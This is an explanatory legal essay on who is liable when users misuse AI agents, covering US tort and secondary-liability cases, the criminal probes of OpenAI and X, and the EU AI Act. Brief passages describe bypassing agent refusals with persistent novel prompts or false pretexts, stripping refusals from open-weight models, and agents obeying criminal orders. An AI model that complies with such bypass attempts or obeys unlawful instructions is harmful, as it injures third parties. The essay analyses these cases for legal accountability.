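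The alternative design must also remain useful. An agent that never logged in with a password its user supplied would have saved the rival's bookings, but it couldn't do much of what people want agents to do. A better alternative is an agent that refuses when the user admits the password is stolen, or that asks the account's registered owner to confirm before it cancels everything. Herbosch accepts measures that improve human oversight as possible alternative designs, but here the confirmation would have to come from someone other than the user.

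The consumer test asks what an ordinary consumer expects of a product, so developers may have raised the standard by advertising how reliably their models refuse harmful requests. However, the test is an odd fit when the consumer is the criminal and the victim is a third party.

The most discouraging precedent for victims is Port Authority v. Arcadian (1999). After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 with explosives made from fertiliser, the building's owner sued the fertiliser's makers, arguing that additives would have made it harder to detonate. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit. It held that the makers had no duty to guard against criminal misuse so remote from the product's purpose, and that the terrorists' acts were a superseding cause.

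Victims of agents can argue that agents differ from fertiliser in two ways. The bombers had to convert the fertiliser, whereas an agent can carry out a break-in without modification. A fertiliser company also can't see how buyers use its product, while a developer that hosts its model can monitor its use and update it. The second difference doesn't apply when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer. If that person has also removed the model's refusals, the developer can add that the product was no longer the one it released. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* explains that makers are generally not responsible for misuse or later alterations that they could not reasonably foresee.

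A user's misuse of a product does not always defeat a claim against its maker. Mukherjee and Chang cite LeBouef v. Goodyear (1980), in which a tyre maker was liable for a high-speed crash because it could foresee that people would fit its tyres to a sports car and drive above their 85-mile-an-hour rating. Speeding is more ordinary than sabotage, but developers already list hacking and fraud among the uses they prohibit, so they would struggle to deny that they foresee those uses.

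Failure to warn is a less promising claim. A product can be defective because its maker did not warn of a foreseeable danger, but Herbosch explains that the warning should go to the user or the people overseeing the product, not the eventual victim. Telling the restaurant owner that the agent can break into computers would be more likely to encourage misuse than prevent it. A warning to the deployer could help, because the deployer might then add its own safeguard.

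Herbosch also suggests treating inadequate training as a manufacturing defect, for which a maker is liable even if it was careful. This would fit a model that failed to learn to refuse a request because its training data was mislabelled. It fits less well if the developer knowingly released a model that would sometimes comply, because a manufacturing defect is normally a departure from the intended design.

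### Version A, with and without a safeguard

Suppose first that the developer skipped a basic safeguard. The owner tells the agent that the password is stolen, and the agent logs in and cancels the bookings without objecting. Other developers' agents routinely refuse such requests, and this developer's tests had shown that its agent did not.

Suppose instead that the agent refuses and the service limits bulk cancellations. The owner forges a letter from the rival, poses as its manager and spends two days finding a prompt nobody has seen before. The agent then cancels the bookings.

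| Issue | Basic safeguard missing | Strong safeguard bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Careless design? | Probably | Probably not |
| Would better design have saved the bookings? | Doubtful, since the owner could have logged in by hand | Doubtful, since the owner was so persistent |
| Does the owner's crime protect the developer? | Probably not, if it had a duty to prevent such crimes | Probably |
| Can the rival recover 40,000 dollars in lost custom? | Probably not | No |
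| Could it recover for 40,000 dollars of spoiled meat? | Possibly | Unlikely |

The missing safeguard makes the developer look careless, but it doesn't necessarily make the developer liable. If the owner had lacked the skill to shut down the freezers without the agent, the rival would have a case against the developer worth taking to a jury for the spoiled meat.

The bypassed safeguard resembles the packaging in Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson (1988). A woman died after someone put cyanide in a bottle of the painkiller Tylenol. The packaging had three tamper-resistant features, and a determined poisoner had defeated them all. A federal court in New York still ruled for the manufacturer and did not require tamper-proof packaging.

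A developer could lose this protection over time. Once a method of bypassing its safeguards is widely known, further attacks using it are foreseeable. If the developer could easily block the method but doesn't, its position is closer to that of a developer with no safeguard. For example, any later criminal can copy the story used by the espionage group that posed as a security firm. Monitoring can have the same effect within a single case. If the deployer's system had alerted its staff to two days of refused requests against the same restaurant, the rival could argue that someone should have closed the account before the owner found a prompt that worked.

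## When does the company behind the agent share in the user's wrongdoing?

American courts usually treat a company as an accomplice only if it took part in the wrong on purpose, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. A company that sells a general-purpose AI agent does not become an accomplice just because it knows that some customers will abuse the agent. The rival in version A still has a good reason to try to prove deliberate participation. Someone who deliberately helps with a tort is liable for the same loss as the person who commits it, so the rule that defeats most negligence claims for purely financial losses should not protect an accomplice.

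### Help, knowledge and intention

Secondary liability is liability for helping or encouraging someone else's wrong. Its main form in American criminal law is aiding and abetting, which requires an act that helps the crime and an intention that the crime succeed.

Two conspiracy cases about suppliers show how a court can tell intention from knowledge. In United States v. Falcone (1940), the Supreme Court held that people who sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers did not join the distillers' conspiracy just by selling to buyers they knew were breaking the law. In Direct Sales v. United States (1943), it upheld the conviction of a drug company that had mailed morphine to a country doctor for years. The doctor ordered far more than any practice could need, and the company had encouraged bulk orders with discounts. From this, the Court inferred that the company wanted the illegal trade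 to continue.

The leading civil case is Halberstam v. Welch (1983). Linda Hamilton lived with a burglar who killed a doctor during a break-in. She kept the accounts and typed letters for his sales of stolen goods. She did not know about that burglary, but a federal appeals court held her liable for the death because she knew she was helping with something illegal and violence was a foreseeable result.

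English criminal law can be stricter with suppliers. In National Coal Board v Gamble (1958), a weighbridge operator told a lorry driver that his load was over the legal limit. The driver said he would risk it, and the operator gave him the ticket he needed to leave. The court upheld the Board's conviction for aiding the driver's offence, even though the Board did not care whether he drove off overloaded. On that reasoning, a deployer whose staff read the restaurant owner's plan and keep the agent running could be an accomplice even if it did not want the rival to suffer. The Serious Crime Act 2007 also makes it an offence to do something capable of assisting a crime while believing that the crime will happen and that the act will help, but a general belief that some customer might commit a crime is not enough.

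English civil law is less likely to hold the makers of general-purpose tools liable for what their customers do. In CBS Songs v Amstrad (1988), record companies sued the maker of a twin-deck cassette recorder that many buyers used for illegal copying. The House of Lords held that Amstrad had given its customers the power to copy but not the authority, and had no control over the machines once it had sold them. A deployer that runs an agent on its own servers could make the same argument about authority, but it could not say that it had no control over the agent.

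### Twitter, the gun makers and an internet provider

The US Supreme Court has decided three cases on secondary liability since 2023. The companies won all three, and no justice dissented.

In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism statute that covers anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance. The family alleged that the companies knew the group recruited on their platforms, yet recommended its posts and removed too few of them. The Supreme Court applied the Halberstam test but required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong. It rejected the claim because the recommendation algorithms had treated the group's posts like any others, and the rest of the complaint was about what the companies had failed to do.

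The Court left open the possibility that a supplier might be liable for providing a routine service in an unusual way, or for selling something very dangerous to a group it knows to be violent. It also held that the more loosely the help is connected to the particular attack, the stronger the victim's proof of the supplier's intention must be.

In Smith & Wesson v. Mexico (2025), Mexico sued over guns that American dealers sold to traffickers supplying Mexican drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse, so Mexico had to show that the makers had broken the law themselves. It accused them of aiding the dealers' illegal sales. The Supreme Court found the accusation too general because Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers had helped with. Supplying all dealers on the same terms without policing them was at most indifference.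 Mexico also objected to military-style designs and guns with Spanish names, but the Court said these appeal to law-abiding buyers too.

The third defendant, Cox Communications, had much more specific information. Sony and other music companies relied on more than 163,000 notices of piracy by Cox's internet customers. They argued that Cox kept repeat offenders online for their subscription fees while cutting off people who didn't pay their bills, and a jury awarded them 1 billion dollars, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a company is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended that infringement. A copyright owner can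 show intent by proving that the company either induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to infringement. Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music* adds that continuing to serve known infringers is not enough.

Cox is a copyright decision, and a state court hearing an ordinary tort claim does not have to follow it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but thought other forms of secondary liability should survive, according to the intellectual-property lawyers' association AIPLA, in *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications* (2026). Still, the law firm Knobbe Martens, in *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*, sees possible implications for generative AI services, and the three decisions point the same way. Applied to the company that sells the restaurant owner's agent, they suggest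 these answers under American law:

| What the company does | Is it an accomplice? |
|---|---|
| Sells the agent to everyone, knowing that some customers will hack | No |
| Has software that flags the owner's account, but nobody reads the alert | Probably not |
| Has staff who read the order to cancel the rival's bookings and leave the account open | Arguable |
| Has staff who help the owner get the agent past a refusal, knowing why | Yes |
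| Advertises the agent as a way to ruin competitors | Probably |

The third row is uncertain because an agent does much more than a social network. Twitter's algorithms showed people the Islamic State's posts, but the agent logs in to the rival's system and deletes the bookings. Because the company's service is directly connected to the wrong, the rival should need less proof of the company's intention on the sliding scale from Taamneh, though it will still need some. The agent processed every word of the owner's order, but only a person's state of mind counts, and in a service that handles millions of tasks, there may be no employee who knew about this one.

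### Does it pay not to look?

The table shows why a company has an incentive not to monitor its customers. Each alert that its staff read brings it closer to liability, whereas a company that never monitors can truthfully say it didn't know. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, for example, the plaintiffs rely on what OpenAI's own investigators allegedly found.

Two early internet cases gave companies a reason not to review the content they carried. In 1991, a federal court held that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory publication that it had carried but not reviewed. In 1995, a New York court treated Prodigy as a publisher, partly because it moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act the next year, partly to stop the law from punishing companies for moderating. Some of the incentive not to review content remains in other areas of law. For example,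 federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse images that they know about, but does not require them to search for such images.

An alert creates legal risk for the company mainly when the company fails to act on it. A company that closes the owner's account as soon as its staff understand the plan has not joined in the wrongdoing, and closing an account costs little. After Taamneh and Cox, even a slow response is unlikely to make the company an accomplice. But a court can treat wilful blindness as knowledge, for example if a manager who strongly suspects a customer of hacking switches off the alerts about that customer. That rule would not cover a company that never built any monitoring, though negligence law might if a court accepts that the company owed the victim a duty.

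Lawmakers could protect companies from liability if they monitor and act promptly on what they find. Copyright law already protects internet providers that, among other things, cut off repeat infringers. But this incentive depends on the threat of liability for companies that don't meet the conditions. An internet provider can now know about piracy and do nothing without becoming liable, so it has less reason to earn the protection.

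### Criminal investigations of AI companies

Florida is testing whether a company can be criminally responsible for what a user did. In April 2026, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. Uthmeier said the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT what gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busiest (Michigan Public, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, 2026).

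The legal theory is aiding and abetting. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office says that someone who aids or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier added that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". But a shop assistant who answered the same questions about ammunition would be guilty of murder only if they knew what the customer was planning and meant to help. Since ChatGPT is not a person, the state would have to show that OpenAI's staff had that knowledge and intent. Its subpoena asked for the company's policies on users' threats, its rules for reporting crimes to the police, and charts of its senior managers.

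An OpenAI spokeswoman called the shooting a tragedy but said the company was not responsible and had shared information with the police, Newsday reported. No criminal charges against OpenAI had become public by early December 2026. Uthmeier filed a civil case on 1 June and was still pursuing it in late September (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). He has also proposed a law with criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). He would have less need for such a law if he were confident of a conviction for aiding and abetting.

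The investigation in France covers a wider range of conduct. Police searched the Paris office of Elon Musk's social network X in February 2026. The suspected offences included letting Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, create sexualised images of women and children, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not appear for questioning in April. In May, investigating judges took over, and the prosecutor asked them to place Musk, xAI and X Corp under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). That step comes before any decision to hold a trial.

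### Whose permission counts?

A company can also commit a wrong of its own through an agent it runs. Amazon accused Perplexity, an AI company, of doing this with Comet, a web browser whose assistant can shop for users. The assistant had the users' permission to access their Amazon accounts, but not Amazon's.

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the store. Perplexity declined to give Comet's assistant a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). In November 2025, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law.

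A 2016 decision, Facebook v. Power Ventures, supported Amazon's position. Facebook's users had willingly shared their passwords with another company, Power. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Facebook could overrule them, so Power broke the Act by continuing to access Facebook after being told to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had yet applied this reasoning to AI agents. Judge Maxine Chesney did so in March 2026, when she ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts, finding that a user's permission did not replace Amazon's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

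The Ninth Circuit overturned her order on 4 August because it concluded that when someone sends the assistant to Amazon, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports. If Perplexity never accessed them, it did not need Amazon's permission. The court examined how the assistant works. It takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions for navigating the site, according to the passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Because the assistant depends on both the user and Perplexity, one could as easily say that they access Amazon's computers together. The EFF, a digital-rights group that supported Perplexity in the case, thinks the court was right because users operate the tool.

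On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case is not over, because the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* suggests that websites may now rely more on their terms of service.

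In version A, this reasoning makes it easier to prosecute the restaurant owner under hacking law and harder to hold the companies liable under it. The owner "accessed" the rival's system by sending the agent there with a stolen password, while the deployer, like Perplexity, did not access it. The ruling gives much less guidance on an agent that works for days on the deployer's own servers with no browser open on the user's computer. In version C, the owner never sent the agent to the rival's system, so it would be odd to say that the owner accessed it, and a court might reconsider whether the deployer did.

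### Laws against supplying the tool

Lawmakers can avoid the difficulties of secondary liability by making it an offence to supply the tool. The prosecutor then does not have to connect the supplier to any particular crime.

England has such an offence for hacking. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is a crime to supply an article, including a program, intending it to be used for hacking or believing that it is likely to be. Taken literally, the second part could cover any developer whose agent is good at finding security flaws, since some buyer is bound to misuse it. Official guidance steers prosecutors away from that reading by having them consider whether a tool has legitimate uses and how its maker sells it. The developer of a mainstream agent should easily pass that test, but someone who strips the refusals from an open-weight model and sells it on a criminals' forum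 should fail it. The Fraud Act 2006 contains a similar offence for articles designed for fraud.

The United States has no equally general federal offence for hacking tools. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who deal in stolen passwords with intent to defraud, so it might apply to whoever sold the owner the password. A separate law bans the sale of devices that are primarily useful for secret eavesdropping. It would not cover a general-purpose agent, which is useful mainly for other things.

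Sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images of real people, have prompted laws against both users and suppliers. The federal Take It Down Act, under which James Strahler was convicted, punishes people who publish such images. Axios notes that it also requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid report. The Act does not punish a company for supplying the software that made the image. English law now makes it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask for one, so a user can commit a crime just by giving the instruction.

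In 2026, Minnesota became the first state to ban tools that produce fake nude images of real people. Platforms that let users make these images face fines of up to $500,000 per violation. Only one legislator voted against the law, according to *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026).

### What Grok's users and maker faced

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X discovered that Grok would undress people, including children, in photographs on request. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports that Musk at one point promoted the trend. The legislative record behind Minnesota's ban includes a study of a social media site's image editor, which produced about 3 million realistic sexualised images in its first 11 days, or 190 a minute. Around 23,000 of them showed children.

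Prosecutors could never pursue most of the people behind 3 million images, but users do face some risk. Anyone who knowingly published one of these images without consent may have broken the Take It Down Act, and xAI sued a user in July 2026. The Act is harder to apply to xAI. Grok often posted its images publicly in reply to a request, so xAI was arguably the publisher, but a prosecutor would still have to show that someone at the company knew about the image.

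Victims and states have therefore turned to other laws. In California, women whom Grok depicted in sexual situations have brought a proposed class action. A federal judge refused in September to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued X Corp. and SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February. The states allege that Grok's makers deliberately kept its safeguards weak to attract users to a product that was falling behind, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), which summarises a Wired report. The complaints cite internal instructions to presume good faith and not to assume that the words "teenage" and "girl" meant a minor. They also allege that xAI sent the national centre for missing and exploited children tens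 of thousands of incomplete reports, and that the centre could not act in 90% of cases as a result.

These allegations are unproven, but they differ from Mexico's complaint against the gun makers. A company that weakens its safeguards because abusive users are good for business looks more like the morphine seller in Direct Sales. The states' case would be even stronger if they could show that xAI's managers had those users in mind.

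Minnesota's ban had the quickest effect. Grok had already changed in the state by the time Judge Donovan Frank ruled on xAI's request to suspend the law, according to *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026). Frank refused the request on 4 September, finding the state could reasonably decide that acting after the images had spread was not enough. But on 2 October a federal appeals court halted the ban while xAI's lawsuit continues, according to *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (Reuters, 2026).

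### Defences for text, and for actions

American companies that face liability for what their users do online often rely on Section 230, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". If someone posts a lie about a rival restaurant on a review site, the restaurant can sue the author but generally not the site.

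An AI model writes its own text, so the company behind it may be a provider of that information rather than just a host. The Act's definition includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Suppose a restaurant's marketing manager dictates a false story about food poisoning at a competitor and the agent emails it word for word. The deployer can plausibly say the information came from the manager. If the manager only says "scare off their customers" and the agent invents the story, that defence is much weaker. Schneier's essay *AI and Liability* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a phone company, which carries other people's words, and a newspaper, which chooses its own. It describes a German ruling from June 2026 that held Google liable for its AI search summaries because they were the company's own expression. German courts do not apply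 Section 230, but an American court could find the reasoning persuasive.

Section 230 has little to do with an agent's actions, because logging in with a stolen password and deleting bookings is not publishing. In HomeAway v. Santa Monica (2019), the Ninth Circuit similarly held that the city could penalise rental websites for processing illegal bookings, because that did not treat them as publishers of the listings. Courts have also allowed some claims about a product's design. In March 2026, a Minnesota judge held that Section 230 did not bar the state's suit against TikTok because the state was complaining about "how the app’s features are designed to facilitate known harm", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok* (2026). Section 230 never blocks federal criminal prosecutions, but it can block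 state ones, so OpenAI might raise it in Florida, though it would have to argue that someone else provided ChatGPT's answers.

The First Amendment, which protects free speech, gives companies a second defence. Courts have not settled whether a model's output is speech. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, Judge Conway was not ready, at that early stage of the case, to hold that it was. Even if it is, the First Amendment does not protect fraud, true threats or speech that is an integral part of a crime. In Rice v. Paladin Enterprises (1997), a contract killer had followed a published manual for hit men, and the victims' families sued the publisher for aiding and abetting murder. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the argument, that it intended criminals to use the book, and no AI company is likely to concede that about its model.

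The free-speech defence is weakest for actions. A law against entering computers with stolen passwords does not become censorship because the intruder uses a language model. Companies could still argue that restricting what a model can write, to stop it from hacking, restricts speech, since computer code can be expressive. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), an appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

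Images fall between these cases, which is why xAI's challenge to the Minnesota ban matters. A picture is a classic form of expression, but the state says it is regulating a tool. The US Justice Department backed xAI, and some free-speech groups thought parts of the law's wording went too far. Judge Frank refused to suspend the ban and left the constitutional question for later. If xAI wins on that question, states will find it harder to ban tools that make harmful images, but a ban on supplying agents built to break into computers would be easier to defend.

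## What does European Union law require?

Neither of the EU's two main laws on harmful AI would compensate the rival in version A for its lost bookings. The AI Act relies on fines, while the Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for physical or psychological harm and some property damage, but not for lost business income. The AI Act now also requires companies to guard against one kind of deliberate misuse, the creation of sexual deepfakes.

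### Who is a "deployer"?

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a "personal non-professional activity". In version A, the developer and the company that sells the agent are both providers. The restaurant owner is the deployer because sabotaging a competitor, though criminal, is a business activity.

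The Act applies to providers that sell into the EU wherever they are established, including American developers based in California, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

The AI Act largely does not apply to people who misuse agents in their private lives. A man who tells an agent to bombard his former partner with messages is acting in his personal life, so on the Act's plain wording he is not a deployer, although he may be guilty of harassment. Someone who lives off fraud is harder to classify, since a regular income suggests a professional activity. The classification makes little practical difference, because the Act is unlikely to deter a fraudster who is not deterred by prison.

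The Act adds little to the restaurant owner's legal problems either. Most of a deployer's duties concern high-risk systems, and the Act has no general rule against using AI to commit a crime, which is a matter for national criminal law.

### Practices the Act bans

Article 5 bans a short list of practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. Two of the bans could apply when an agent follows unethical instructions. The first is on manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions, and the second is on exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A shop owner who has an agent frighten confused pensioners into handing over their savings would probably break the second ban. Fines can reach 35 million euros or, for larger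 companies, 7% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

The companies behind the agent must also consider these bans. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that complying with them may require safeguards in an agent's design. However, breaking into a competitor's computer is not on the list, so version A involves no prohibited practice.

In 2026, lawmakers added a ban that deals with misuse much more directly. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. A provider breaks it by supplying a system intended for that purpose. A provider of a general-purpose system can break it too, if two conditions are met:

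- The system's design or abilities make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that result reliably, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about.

The preamble lists possible safeguards, including refusal training, filters and systems that detect abuse. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Providers must account for foreseeable attempts to get around them. If an attempt succeeds, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures, and what is reasonable depends partly on how it released the system. A company that runs its own chatbot can block a successful workaround, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can't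 change copies already downloaded.

This standard resembles negligence, but a provider can't argue that it has no duty to control its users, because the rule exists to address their misuse.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. A teenager who makes fake nudes of a classmate at home is probably not a deployer, so any punishment would have to come from national criminal law.

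Lawmakers could write a similar rule for agents that break into computers, but it would be harder to apply because security firms have legitimate reasons to test computer systems for weaknesses. A provider that refused all such tests would lose those firms as customers, whereas it could refuse every request to undress a stranger in an image without consent and lose no legitimate customers.

### High-risk systems and foreseeable misuse

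The Act's longest list of duties applies to high-risk systems. These are either safety components of regulated products, such as lifts, or systems with a listed use, such as recruitment, credit scoring or policing. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose that may result from human behaviour the provider could reasonably predict. The definition is not limited to lawful behaviour.

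Suppose a company sells an agent that ranks job applicants, and a manager tells it to put every woman at the bottom. The company could easily predict this misuse, even though it is not the agent's intended purpose. As the provider of a high-risk system, the company must assess such risks, reduce them and make human oversight possible. The manager's employer, as the deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, monitor the system and generally keep its logs for at least six months.

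A general-purpose agent is harder to classify because it can do tasks as different as ranking job applicants and booking flights. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat it as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's advertising showed the agent choosing between job applicants. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* adds that a company can't avoid the high-risk classification by dividing the work among several agents, because the assessment covers the whole system. The May 2026 draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

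Misuse can also move the provider's duties to the customer. If the company clearly rules out using its agent for recruitment and an employer does so anyway, the employer has changed the agent's intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under the 2026 amendments, the original company is then no longer the provider of that system. If that company clearly specified that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system, it does not have to hand over its documentation.

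None of this fits version A well. Sabotaging a restaurant is not on the high-risk list, so the agent would be high-risk only because of something else it could do. Its provider would then have to consider risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The rival could cite the freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects, but that would be weak grounds for a duty to prevent the agent from cancelling dinner reservations.

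### What the model's developer must do

The duties that come closest to version A fall on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. These are the most capable models, whose effects could spread widely enough to seriously harm public safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can designate others. According to the Commission's guidance on agents, a model's autonomy and ability to use tools can decide whether the Commission designates it.

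The developer of such a model must test it, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes help with cyberattacks among the risks to examine. These duties also apply to open-weight models with systemic risk, although the Act exempts other open models from some of the paperwork.

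The developer in version A may therefore have to assess how readily its model helps people hack, and reduce that risk. But the duty concerns the model's large-scale effects. One restaurant's empty tables are not a systemic risk, though a flaw that made the agent obey anyone with a stolen password might be. A developer that had taken proper steps would not break the Act just because one user managed to misuse the model.

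The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission considers a typical agent to be an AI system built on a general-purpose model, so the rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models both apply, but it calls its thinking on agents preliminary. The 2026 amendments do mention "Agentic AI", in a list of codes for the organisations that assess high-risk systems.

Transparency rules also require providers to design agents that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The Commission's guidance on this requirement gives agents as an example, according to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*. If the restaurant owner tells the agent to phone the rival's diners and pose as the rival's manager, and the agent does so, its provider could be in breach.

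These duties start at different times, and the 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment |
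| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk safety components of regulated products |

The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The rival can complain to them. If one company made both the model and the agent, the AI Office would normally handle the case. Otherwise, a national authority would supervise the agent and the AI Office would supervise the model. The rival would receive no money from a fine, because the fines the AI Office collects go into the EU's general budget.

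### Compensation for defective software

A victim can seek compensation through product liability. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) updates rules from 1985 that make manufacturers liable without proof of fault. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. (In May, the European Parliament and Council's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this date from 9 December.) A major update can bring an older agent under the new rules, because a substantially modified product counts as a new one.

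The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. If a state misses the deadline, victims there normally can't rely on the directive against a company, although they may be able to claim compensation from the state.

Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the buyer's computer or in the cloud, an issue on which American courts still disagree. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a hobbyist gives away a model under an open-source licence and a company builds it into a paid agent, the company is liable for the model's defects and the hobbyist is not.

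The company that sells the agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer. The developer can be liable too, as the maker of a defective component, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. No contract can take these rights away from the victim.

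A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to learn. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a victim needs more than evidence that another company's model refuses more often.

The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the victim has presented a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of damage. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim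 shows that one is likely but would be excessively difficult to prove, for example because the technology is complex. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. According to the preamble, a victim does not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof would be too difficult.

### Is a crime a foreseeable use?

Two passages in the directive's preamble help companies whose customers commit crimes. One says that foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as misuse by a child or by a machine operator who loses concentration. The other limits foreseeable use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". An order to hack a competitor is predictable, but it is neither lawful nor reasonable. The company can therefore argue that its agent is safe in every use that counts under the directive.

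That argument is good but not conclusive. A preamble guides how courts interpret a directive but is not binding by itself, and the binding text lists foreseeable use as only one of the circumstances that courts must consider. The preamble also accepts that a product can be defective because criminals can exploit a security hole. A company could answer that a security hole lets outsiders use a product against its owner, whereas the agent in version A did exactly what its user wanted.

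Victims have a stronger argument when EU law specifically requires a safeguard. Under one part of the definition, a product is defective if it lacks the safety required by law, whether or not the user acted lawfully. Suppose a woman develops medically diagnosed depression after a colleague uses a chatbot to make fake nude images of her. If the chatbot lacked the safeguards that the AI Act now requires, she could argue that this made it defective.

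The preamble to the 2026 amendments mentions risks to health and lasting psychological harm, which counters an objection the company might raise, that the ban protects privacy and dignity rather than health. No court has yet decided such a case, but her case looks much stronger than the rival's.

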